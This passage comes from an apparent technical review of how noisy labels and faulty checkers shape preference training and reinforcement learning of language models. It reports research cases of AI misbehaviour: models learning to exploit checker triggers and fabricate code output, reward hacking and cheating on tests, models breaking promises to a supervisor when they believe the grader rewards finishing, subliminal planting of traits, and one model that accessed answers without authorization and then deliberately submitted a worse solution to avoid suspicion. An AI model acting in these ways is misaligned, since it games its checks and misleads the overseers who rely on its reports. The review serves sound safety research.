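answers of each kind. In their own work, 747 of each guaranteed an error of no more than 24% for a reward model with a $J$ of 0.46. For a $J$ of 0.1, the same precision would require about 16,000 of each. This is a cautious bound, and fewer would usually do, but the square of $J$ in the denominator means that the weakest checkers are also the most expensive to measure.

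## Errors that depend on what the answer looks like

Extra pairs average out random errors, but they can't average out an error that always points the same way. Suppose short and long answers are equally good, but the marks favor the shorter answer in 52% of pairs. An estimate of that share from $n$ pairs misses the true value of 50% by about

$$\sqrt{0.02^2 + \frac{0.25}{n}}$$

The first term is the systematic error and the second is chance. The two are equal at 625 pairs, where the typical miss is 2.8 percentage points. With 10,000 pairs the typical miss is 2.06 points, and no amount of data brings it below 2.

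Meanwhile, a larger dataset makes the tilt toward short answers easier to learn, and the model learns this error more precisely. In 100 pairs, a two-point tilt is less than half the typical chance variation, so a model is unlikely to pick it up. In 10,000 pairs, the tilt is four times the typical chance variation for a dataset that size, and in a million it is 40 times.

### Random flips and flips tied to length

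Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's conversation data and flipped between 10% and 40% of the marks. They chose which pairs to flip either at random or by the length of the answers, in which case the flips made shorter answers look better. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the trained model favored the right answer. Dr. DPO is an earlier variant of DPO built to withstand wrong marks, and GAPO is the method they propose.

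| Marks flipped | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, by length | GAPO, random | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 51.7 | 65.4 | 62.1 | 65.6 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 54.3 | 64.2 | 49.2 | 64.9 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 54.3 | 62.7 | 48.3 | 62.8 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 44.9 | 59.8 | 52.0 |

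Flipping 10% of the marks at random lowered DPO's score by one point, while flipping 10% based on answer length lowered it by 11.6. DPO's scores don't fall steadily as more marks are flipped, and they come without error bars, so differences of two or three points may be chance, but the gap of more than ten points between random and length-based flips probably isn't.

So few flips probably did so much damage because quality is a weak clue in this dataset. Suppose the shorter answer was chosen in half of the original pairs, and every flip moved the mark from the longer answer to the shorter. After flipping 10% of the pairs, the shorter answer is chosen in 60% of them. A model that recognizes quality as well as the clean DPO model did, regardless of length, would match 60.6% of the marks. Length and quality then fit the data almost equally well, and length is much easier to learn. After flipping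 20%, the shorter answer is chosen in 70% of pairs, while the model that recognizes quality would match only 58% of the marks. A model that used length alone would get about half of the clean test pairs right, which is close to DPO's result.

Dr. DPO worked for the first 10% and then fell below one half. Methods of this kind tend to give less weight to pairs that conflict with what the model has learned so far, so once the model has learned to prefer shorter answers, they tend to give less weight to the correct pairs.

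GAPO instead nudges the model's parameters in the direction that hurts the current batch most, and gives less weight to pairs whose margins drop sharply. It held up best, but its weights only roughly identify flipped pairs. When Cho, Kim and Kim flipped 20% of marks at random, only 30.1% of the pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth had flipped marks. With 40% of marks flipped by length, GAPO did no better than DPO.

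Errors tied to a feature are not always worse than random ones. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) trained simulated robots from comparisons between short stretches of movement. They made errors more likely when the two movements were similar, when they differed greatly in the force applied at the joints, or when the reward model was unsure which was better. They then tested RIME, a leading method for filtering out wrong comparisons. In some settings it did far worse than it had with random errors, and in most settings methods with no filter outperformed it. But on a walking robot, RIME did better with errors tied to joint force than with random ones, and the difference grew with the error rate.

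Wrong marks on two nearly equal movements are presumably the hardest for a filter to catch, because a filter detects marks that strongly contradict the learned reward, and these contradict it only slightly. Li and colleagues also found that the errors of language models acting as judges resembled these feature-linked errors more than random ones.

### Wrong answers that the model already gives

A wrong entry in an answer key is a different kind of systematic error, because it rewards the same wrong answer every time the problem comes up. The harm depends on how often the model gives that answer.

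Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 12,769 mathematics problems whose keys contained only wrong answers, all taken from the model's own mistakes. The trained model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct keys, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on harder competition problems. It did about as well as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than it had before training.

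The rewards looked good. The model earned two and a half times as much reward on the wrong answer keys as on the right ones, because it already tended to give those wrong answers. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop.

They also tried answer keys filled with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, and these did even worse, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. These keys differ from the random errors discussed so far. Random flips still reward correct answers more often than wrong ones, as long as the flip rate is below one half. Here correct answers were never rewarded, and the only rewards went to accidental matches, perhaps mostly from guesses with little reasoning behind them. The result therefore doesn't show that random error is the more dangerous kind.

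At realistic error rates the order is probably reversed, with random errors doing less harm than the model's own mistakes. If a tenth of the key were random numbers, the model would almost never match them, so all its answers to those problems would score zero and GRPO would learn nothing from them. If that tenth were the model's own mistakes, it would often match them and be rewarded for it. Zhu and Kang measured only the second case, where getting a tenth of the keys wrong lowered scores by 1.5 points on average.

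Correcting for the error rate didn't help. Zhu and Kang tried five improved versions of GRPO with half of the answer keys wrong, including one that used the true error rates. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean keys. Such a correction rescales the reward as if errors were spread evenly over all answers, but these errors were concentrated on the few wrong answers the model gave most often.

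Earlier experiments had suggested that even a completely wrong answer key was nearly harmless. Zhu and Kang rechecked the dataset from those experiments and found that at least 16% of the answers labeled wrong were right, usually because the original key listed only one of several valid answers or the checker failed to recognize an equivalent form.

### When people make the same mistake

Different people also tend to make mistakes on the same comparisons. Several reviewers comparing the same two videos of a robot may all overlook a ball that is barely visible. In Jha's data, experts and crowdworkers sometimes chose opposite winners even when each group was unanimous, so at least one group was wrong in those cases.

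Zhu and Kang measured how much real annotation errors lower the scores of models trained on BIRD, a widely used collection of questions paired with the database queries that answer them. One researcher corrected a sample of 600 training examples and another checked each correction. They found errors in 372, or 62%. Models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected examples than on the originals. The correction for known error rates again brought no consistent benefit.

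The comparison doesn't separate the effect of consistent mistakes from that of careless ones, since there was no version with the same number of random errors. But it shows how easily a developer could miss the problem. About a third of the examples in BIRD's test set had needed correcting too, and Zhu and Kang used the corrected version. On the original test set, a model that had learned the annotators' habitual mistakes would have received credit for repeating them.

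Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language models, used as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent judges. By the formula for clustered errors, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between the judges' errors, and at that correlation even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to only 2.3 independent judges. Statistical methods that estimate and discount what the judges have in common have had mixed results. One beat majority voting on most benchmarks, while in another study such methods closed at most 11% of the gap to an independent panel. Neither has been tried in training.

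Another way to address these errors is to give reviewers better evidence for each judgment. Zhu and Kang's correctors could run a query and look at the result, which didn't depend on the original annotators' mistakes. This option isn't available for tasks such as deciding whether a model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argued that such tasks have no independent result to check against and that reviewers tend to miss the same things.

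A third approach is to rank answers by their source instead of asking people to judge each one. This removes the mistakes reviewers share, but introduces a bias toward whatever the better source does consistently.

### Differences that no reader can see

Source-ordered training teaches a model every consistent difference between two sources, even one that isn't visible in any single answer. One example is the tendency to give in to users that Blank and colleagues traced to the Olmo 3 pairs. Experiments on subliminal learning show that models can learn even very faint differences.

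Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect. Syla and Li (2026) describe an example in their lecture notes, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. A language model is told that it loves owls and then writes sequences of random-looking numbers. A second model learns to imitate the numbers. It becomes much more likely to name the owl when asked for its favorite animal, though nothing it trained on mentioned animals.

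More data makes this worse. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) used a Qwen2.5-7B model with a preference for cats to generate the number sequences, then trained other copies of Qwen2.5-7B on them. They trained all the parameters in some copies, and in others only a small add-on called a low-rank adapter, which restricts how the model can change. With 10,000 sequences, only the most restricted copies picked up the preference. With 500,000, every version did. Training 40 times on the same 10,000 sequences did not have the same effect as adding new ones.

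Feng and colleagues suggest that a flexible model can memorize a small set, but that as the set grows, it becomes simpler to learn what all the examples have in common, which here was the teacher's fondness for cats. Training repeatedly on the same dataset therefore makes a model more likely to memorize individual errors, whereas with a larger dataset it tends to learn the errors that the examples share.

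Restricting the model more tightly didn't protect it either. With 25,800 sequences, the copy that could change everything named the cat 3% of the time, and the most restricted copy did so 87% of the time. In DPO, raising $\beta$ from 0.04 to 0.16, which holds the model closer to its reference, also strengthened the hidden preference, though raising it further to 0.64 reversed some or all of the increase. Feng and colleagues reported results for the learning rate that transferred the preference most strongly, so these results show what can happen rather than what usually happens. When they instead picked the rate that best predicted new sequences, the preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred, but those for owls and dogs mostly disappeared.

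They also tested preference pairs built much like the contrasting-instruction pairs described earlier. A small OLMo 2 model answered 125,000 questions twice, once with an instruction to love owls and once without, and the answer given with the instruction was always the chosen one. Word filters and a judge model removed every pair with a visible trace of owls. Training on 4,000 random pairs from the rest barely changed how often the model wrote about owls. Training on the 4,000 pairs that the owl instruction explained best clearly changed it, except with the least restricted adapter.

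The selection rule comes from Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), whose paper has the same title as the lecture notes. For a pair with prompt $x$, chosen answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, they compute

$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x, s)}{\pi(y_l \mid x, s)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}$$

where $s$ is an instruction such as "You really love owls." A positive score means that the instruction makes the model favor the chosen answer more than it otherwise would. For most pairs the score is tiny and has no visible connection with owls. But small scores with the same sign add up over thousands of pairs, while scores of mixed sign mostly cancel. Average evidence about quality works in exactly the same way, so a method that can learn from a faint quality gap can also learn from a faint fondness for owls.

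Aden-Ali and colleagues applied the rule to ordinary preference data. Training on the selected English pairs made a model answer in Spanish, and other selections gave it the persona of an evil ruler. The effects carried over to models from other families. The researchers chose the pairs deliberately, so an unmanipulated dataset should have much weaker effects. But developers do filter their data, and a filter can unintentionally select for a trait.

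Having one model write both answers removes differences between authors, but the judge's leanings can still reach the trained model through the labels alone. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral model write all the number sequences and a second copy, told to love a certain animal, choose between them. After DPO on these choices, the neutral model's preference for lions rose by 9.5 points compared with a control, and reversing the labels lowered it by 3.7. The effect was similar for cats but barely present for pandas. The judge's choices came from its internal probabilities. When it stated its choices in words, as judges normally do, the effects were weaker and often went the wrong way, so the risk from ordinary judges is still unclear.

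### How to look for such errors

The first step is to take a sample of pairs with trusted labels and measure the flip rate separately for different kinds of pair. In the example with 10% of marks flipped toward shorter answers, grouping pairs by the overall length of their answers could hide the pattern, with a flip rate of 10% in every group. Grouping them by whether the chosen answer is the shorter or longer of the two would show rates of 17% and zero, respectively. The same applies to any feature that can differ within a pair, such as hedging, bullet points or a confident tone. Topic is a property of the prompt, which both answers share, so grouping pairs by topic is enough.

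The flip rate is worth measuring separately at each level of difficulty, because errors often concentrate on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that worked without an answer key and rejected 0.6% of correct answers in the easiest quarter of problems but 49.0% in the hardest. Developers can't measure the flip rate on tasks too hard for anyone to grade, so they can only look at how it changes with difficulty over the range that people can grade. If it rises steadily toward one half, the ordering probably can't be trusted beyond that range. A constant rate is reassuring, but it can't rule out a sudden change on harder tasks.

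The effect of style is easier to test when a judge or checker supplies the marks, because researchers can rewrite a correct answer in an equivalent form and see whether the verdict changes. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that did this for four configurations of common mathematics checkers. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer.

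These splits reveal only errors tied to features that somebody thought to measure. They also miss any bias that the trusted labels share. If the people checking the sample prefer short answers too, the flipped pairs will look correct. A developer who tests 20 splits at the usual 5% standard should expect about one false alarm, so a suspicious group needs to be checked again on a fresh sample.

Next, the developer can keep the prompts, replace both source models with a pair from another family, and train again. If a change in the student appears only with the first pair, it probably comes from a habit of those models. Choosing sources from a different family than the student also helps. When Feng and colleagues trained other models on a million sequences from the Qwen model that favored cats, another Qwen model named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, and a Llama model did so in only a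 few percent. But swapping sources can't reveal a habit that both pairs share, and larger models from different developers may well share many.

Combining sources can cancel some of the differences between chosen and rejected answers. Suppose the chosen answer is the longer one in 82% of pairs from one set and 40% from another. In a mixture with 24% of its pairs from the first set and 76% from the second, the chosen answer is longer about half of the time. This works only to the extent that the model can't tell which set a pair came from. Otherwise it can learn to favor long answers in the first set's style and short ones in the second's. Balancing length also doesn't correct unmeasured differences, and may strengthen one that the larger set contains.

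For differences that nobody thought to measure, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, offer a different kind of search. Their tool, SALVE, looks for the instruction that would best explain a dataset:

1. It leaves the model's parameters alone and trains a "soft prompt", a string of numbers that takes the place of the system prompt, until the model fits the data as well as possible.
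2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt in words.
3. It builds up the reply sentence by sentence, keeping the sentences that fit the data best.

SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number sequences from models that preferred a particular animal, while most other methods never did. It also worked on preference pairs selected with Aden-Ali and colleagues' rule. It was less reliable when Hu and colleagues used data from a model whose preference came from altering its internal activity rather than from an instruction.

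Each of these datasets had one planted trait. Ordinary source-ordered pairs differ in many ways, and SALVE might describe only the strongest difference, which could be that the chosen answers are more competent. Its description is also limited to what fits in a few sentences of instruction. A description with nothing alarming in it is therefore weak evidence that a model would learn nothing else from the pairs.

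## Errors the model learns to trigger

In a fixed set of pairs, an error stays as common as it was when the developer collected the data. In reinforcement learning, its frequency can change because the model writes the answers that the checker scores. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that each update changes the data the model learns from next.

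Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers and half of them are right. The checker rejects ten right answers because they contain fractions, and accepts ten wrong answers because they contain a certain phrase. The errors balance at first, and the checker accepts 500 answers, as a perfect one would. Then training makes rejected answers rarer and accepted ones more common. The model stops writing fractions, so the wrongful rejections disappear. It also uses the phrase more, so the wrongful acceptances multiply.

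The second kind of error is exploitable, meaning that it rewards bad answers and the model can learn to trigger it. Random errors aren't exploitable, because nothing in an answer predicts them.

### Refreshing a fixed set of pairs

A developer may train in rounds and collect new pairs before each one. The errors in the pairs stay the same if the same two outside models always supply the answers, but they can compound if the model in training supplies the chosen ones.

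Suppose a bad habit appears in 20% of a model's answers and 10% of a weaker model's. By the formula for DPO's ideal solution, with β = 1, training the model to prefer its own answers to the weaker model's raises the habit's frequency to 36%. Before each later round, the developer replaces the chosen answers with new ones from the latest model and keeps the weaker model's answers as the rejected ones. Training then continues from the latest model, and the frequency rises to 74% after the second round and nearly 99% after the third. Reusing the original pairs in every round would raise it to 56% and then 74%. Real training changes the model less than the ideal solution does, but replacing the chosen answers widens the gap between the two sources, and the next round trains on that wider gap.

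Good habits compound in the same way, which is why developers refresh the pairs. Refreshing is risky because the developer tested the ordering on the original model and now applies it to a different one. If training has made the model worse in some respect, the new pairs still mark its answers as chosen.

In a third option, the latest model writes both answers and a judge chooses between them. This is close to reinforcement learning in large steps, and the model can learn to trigger the judge's errors over successive rounds, but the developer can inspect the answers between rounds.

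### Delay, plateau or collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a checker to study how they are exploited. The task was decimal arithmetic, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program could compute every answer, they could track both the faulty checker's reward and the oracle reward, which is the score a fully correct judge would give.

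They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, with a variant of GRPO. At each of 500 steps, the model wrote four answers to each of 64 new questions. The table shows the percentage of test questions the models then answered correctly on one attempt.

| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
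| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in a common mathematical format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

With random errors and wrongful rejections, accuracy mostly lagged behind the clean run but ended near it. An exception was OLMo, which reached only 80.0% when the checker rejected half of its right answers at random. More training might have closed the gap, but the experiment didn't show that. When the checker rejected a certain format, the models stopped using it and then learned normally. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every answer in English, which at first meant nearly every right answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive words that confused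 the language detector.

The checker that accepted near misses caused a plateau because by about step 50 it was accepting almost every wrong answer. Almost every group of four then had equal rewards, so the advantages were zero. "Certainly" had a similar effect. The models started their answers with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. With 16 attempts per question, this Qwen model solved 90.0% of the questions, against 91.0% for the clean run, so it had kept the ability but had not become reliable. It may not have learned much either, because the untrained Qwen already scored 53.3% when Egashira and colleagues made its sampling less random. Compared with that score, 64.3% is a smaller gain than the first row of the table suggests.

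With "Python", the models wrote Python-like code rather than just inserting the word into an ordinary solution. They couldn't run the code, so they made up its output. One answer to the sum above was −33.054, when the correct result is 79.637. The checker rewarded such answers, and training made them more common until the models had almost stopped solving the problems.

These patterns held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Two other training algorithms gave similar results.

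### Which triggers take over

The two words had such different effects because of the behavior that came with them. Egashira and colleagues measured this with a trigger's conditional advantage, $C$:

$$C = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers that contain the trigger, and $a_1$ to $a_n$ are the advantages that a perfect checker would give them. Suppose one of four answers is right. A perfect checker would give it an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. The conditional advantage is then 0.58 for a phrase that appears in the right answer and one wrong answer, and −0.58 for a phrase that appears in two wrong answers.

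To test whether this number predicts the outcome, Egashira and colleagues sampled 10,240 answers from the untrained model and picked out three-word phrases that appeared in 5–15% of them. They then trained a separate model for each of about 60 phrases, with a checker that accepted any answer containing that phrase. Four of these runs show the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
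|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases that usually came with correct work led to a plateau, however common they were at the start. For phrases that came with worse work, the outcome depended on how common the phrase was. The model trained on "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions without answering, while the model trained on "let me verify" dropped the phrase and learned arithmetic.

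The starting error rate predicted these results poorly. "To the result" and "reason step by" caused wrongful acceptances at similar rates before training, but final accuracy was 68% with the first and 2% with the second. A checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random did far less damage than either. In another test, Egashira and colleagues changed a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer to accept them on one side only. This lowered the starting error rate but made the final result worse, probably because training now pushed the model to guess too high or too low. Youden's index, which predicts the direction of learning under random errors, does not capture these effects because it describes only the answers the model writes at the time of measurement.

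The importance of frequency follows from how GRPO works. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple rule for how much one batch of training raises the log-weight $\theta$ of a behavior:

$$\Delta\theta = k\,f\,\bar{A}$$

where $f$ is the share of answers that show the behavior, $\bar{A}$ is their average advantage under the reward actually used, and $k$ is a constant of the training setup. If two behaviors earn the same advantage, one that appears in 12.8% of answers gains log-weight about twice as fast as one that appears in 5.9%, and its lead then grows. OLMo's answers were right about 16% of the time at the start. "Reason step by" was nearly as common as right answers and presumably much easier to learn, while "let me verify" started well behind.

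The Beam report applied this approach to behaviors relevant to alignment, over 318 training runs. It found that a behavior's frequency before reinforcement learning, combined with its advantage under the reward, was a better predictor of how the behavior would change than frequency alone. This suggests that the arithmetic results reflect something general about reinforcement learning.

However, conditional advantage is hard to calculate in practice because it requires a list of possible triggers and a trusted checker for the sample. Egashira and colleagues had both because they planted the triggers. A developer with an ordinary checker would first have to discover what triggers its errors.

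The harm also depends on the starting model and how often the trigger works. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger did not harm it. When a wrong answer containing "python" was rewarded only 80% of the time, training was slow but the models didn't fully collapse. At 50%, the models did not exploit the trigger, probably because right answers were always rewarded.

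### Leaky tests that did little harm

A planted trigger works on every question, but the errors of real checkers may not. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that nobody had planted. MBPP, a widely used collection of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 of the problems, using either the original tests or those from MBPP+ as the reward, with five runs of 400 steps for each. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the criteria for success before collecting the data.

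The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the extra tests did. On 292 problems not used in training, graded with the extra tests, the models trained on the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher than those trained on the original tests (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). About 15% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, and this share didn't grow during training.

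So the model received unearned reward without learning to get more of it. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, and the weak tests failed to catch them. The wrong programs also had little in common. On the problem whose tests let through the most, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different. A mistake that passes the tests for one problem gets no reward on the next, so the model had no single trick to learn, unlike in the "python" case.

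In most groups, right and wrong programs that passed the tests got the same advantage, so training did not favor the wrong ones. But in about 12% of the groups with any passing program, every program that passed was a false positive, so training reinforced only wrong code. This could have made false positives more common over time. Zhang trained two other small models for 800 steps and again found no increase, although the test for one of them was too weak to rule it out.

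The result offers limited reassurance because training raised scores on the new problems by only about two points on average, which left little improvement for the errors to spoil. A loss of 0.75 points, Zhang's upper bound, would be about a third of that gain. The models also had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the problems were short. A larger model working on long programs would have more chances to find a weakness that many tests share, such as a file that controls how the tests run.

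Zhang audited every false positive from the main experiment and found that about 48% contained incorrect code, with a 95% interval from 36% to 61%. Most of the others failed for reasons such as mistakes in the extra tests or inputs that the problem didn't allow. Even a better set of tests needs checking before a developer relies on it as ground truth.

### What other studies add

Gupta and Joshi compared 58 studies and similarly concluded that the harm an error does depends less on its rate than on whether the model can find and reproduce it. Exploitable errors caused plateaus or collapse, while random ones mostly slowed learning. Systematic errors that the model couldn't trigger, including Zhang's leaky tests and the wrong answer keys discussed earlier, lowered accuracy gradually or had little effect.

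Language models acting as judges are a common source of exploitable errors, because many approve certain answers for reasons unrelated to quality. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, training against a judge collapsed in five of ten runs on mathematics problems. In another, researchers planted eight biases in judges, and models learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps. A developer who checks only the first hundred steps could easily miss such a problem.

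Their survey also supports the idea that an error's starting frequency matters. In one study, six models first learned to imitate worked solutions, of which only 1.2% involved cheating on the tests. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without that first stage, two of eight models learned to cheat, but their performance only levelled off. Another study found that models learned to cheat most readily when they could rarely earn reward honestly.

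The checker's error rate can also change when the model isn't deliberately exploiting it. One checker that worked without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one, presumably because the strong model's mistakes were more plausible. In a study where models learned from their own majority vote, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

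This evidence comes from a narrow set of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few used a model with more than 32 billion parameters. Most tasks were mathematical. Some central results depend on a single training run or a single judge. Gupta and Joshi therefore compare only the direction of effects across studies. Their main conclusion seems well supported for small models doing mathematics, but it is unknown whether the same share of errors would be exploitable in long research tasks.

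### Exploiting the signal knowingly

A model can learn to trigger an error without representing the checker. The models that wrote "python" may have just repeated what had earned reward. A model that reasons about its checker would be harder to contain, because it could look for weaknesses it had never triggered by accident. A low starting frequency would offer much less protection against such a model.

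Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. It is difficult to observe because a model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs:

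1. They made two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one copy on documents which implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership values honesty. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. OpenAI, whose researchers took part, describes such documents as imitation academic papers, news articles and textbooks.
3. They gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor, and compared how often they broke it.

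They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that targeted capability, with no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during reinforcement learning. Across 14 coding tests, the model also became more likely to follow the grader's supposed preferences on style, such as which quotation marks to use, while its response to other authorities changed much less.

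Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behavior by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 points for the ordinary version.

These experiments show that beliefs about the grader can control what a model does, but not how often a model would find and exploit a real weakness unprompted. There are signs that some models do. The two o3 versions reasoned openly about their graders in 30–32% of transcripts on tests designed to bring this out. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

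Reward-seeking may not grow in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is a smaller project than o3 and probably had much less reinforcement learning, which might explain the difference, but any explanation is a guess with only two model families to compare.

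### Why such traits spread

Nobody has to reward a trait directly for it to become more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this with an equation that George Price devised for natural selection. In its simplest form, the change in the average level of a trait is

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}$$

where $z$ is the level of the trait in an answer, $w$ is how strongly training reproduces that answer, and $\bar w$ is the average of $w$. Suppose 20% of all answers mention the grader, compared with 30% of the rewarded ones. If half of the answers earn reward and training reproduces only those, the covariance is 0.05 and $\bar w$ is 0.5, so mentions of the grader rise by 10 points, to 30%. It makes no difference whether mentioning the grader helped to earn the reward or merely accompanied something that did.

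Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring these pressures. It is meant to identify which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the cause.

Variety in training may be one such pressure. Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to make reward-seeking more likely, because tracking what the grader rewards works across many environments. The Beam report's rule gives a rough idea of why varied training would favor a general strategy. Suppose training covers 100 kinds of task equally. A habit that helps with only one kind, and appears in half of the answers there, is present in 0.5% of all answers. A general strategy might appear in 1% of answers to every kind of task. If both earn the same advantage, the general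 strategy gets twice the push, even though the habit is 50 times as common on the one kind of task where it helps.

*Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate, however unlikely it is at the start. Developers usually add variety when a model has learned the wrong lesson from a narrow set of tasks, but Højmark and colleagues argue that this may not work against reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model that guesses correctly what each new grader rewards will earn as much as an honest model, so training won't favor the honest one. A model trained on fixed pairs has less opportunity to learn this strategy, because nothing it writes is scored.

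### Trusted checks and repaired tests

Egashira and colleagues tested a defense that replaces the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker at one step in ten was enough for models that would have plateaued to keep improving, though with a delay. The models still triggered the error, but they combined the trigger with correct work. Since the faulty checker then accepted everything, its steps had almost no effect, and the models learned from the perfect checker's steps alone.

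This worked less well against collapse. With "python" as the trigger, using one trusted step in ten only slowed the decline, and it took one in two to prevent it. The faulty steps were training the model to stop solving the problems, so the trusted steps had to undo that damage as well as teach.

Using trusted verdicts on one step in ten requires 12,800 of them over 500 steps, at 256 answers per step. That many are easy to get for arithmetic problems, but not when each verdict takes a specialist an afternoon. Choosing carefully what to check can reduce the number needed. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, models learning from their own majority vote avoided collapse when researchers obtained correct labels for a selected 20% of the problems, but not when they chose the 20% at random. None of this helps with tasks that have no trusted verdicts.

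Repairing the checker takes less work when its errors are concentrated in a few problems. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count predicted the problems on which the model would later receive unearned reward, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for the worst 18 of the 250 problems would remove about half of the false positives. At the scale Zhang studied, the false positives did little harm to the model, so the main benefit would be a reward that measures progress accurately.

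Repairs to model judges help but are less complete. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers retrained a judge on examples of its known weaknesses. This prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. But a new search found further weaknesses, which fooled the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time. A model in training carries out a similar search, so one round of repairs may only postpone the problem.

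### Limits on drift and changes of source

The most common safeguard against exploitation is a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Under this penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's weight on every answer that earns a reward of 1 by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not the answer is correct. The ratio of right answers to wrong answers that pass the checker is therefore the same as in the reference model.

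Suppose 20% of the model's answers to a question are right, 1% are wrong but fool the checker, and the rest are wrong and rejected. With β = 0.2, the ideal solution gives right answers 93% of the time and answers that fool the checker 5% of the time. On a harder question, where only 0.1% of answers are right and 1% fool the checker, the same penalty leads to 6% right answers and 57% that fool the checker. Raising β to 0.5 cuts the 57% to 7%, but then only 0.7% of answers are right. So the penalty protects well on questions the model can already answer, but on hard ones it limits exploitation only by limiting learning too. The studies in Gupta and Joshi's comparison of defenses tested regularization only against random errors, so there is little direct evidence of how well it works against exploitable ones.

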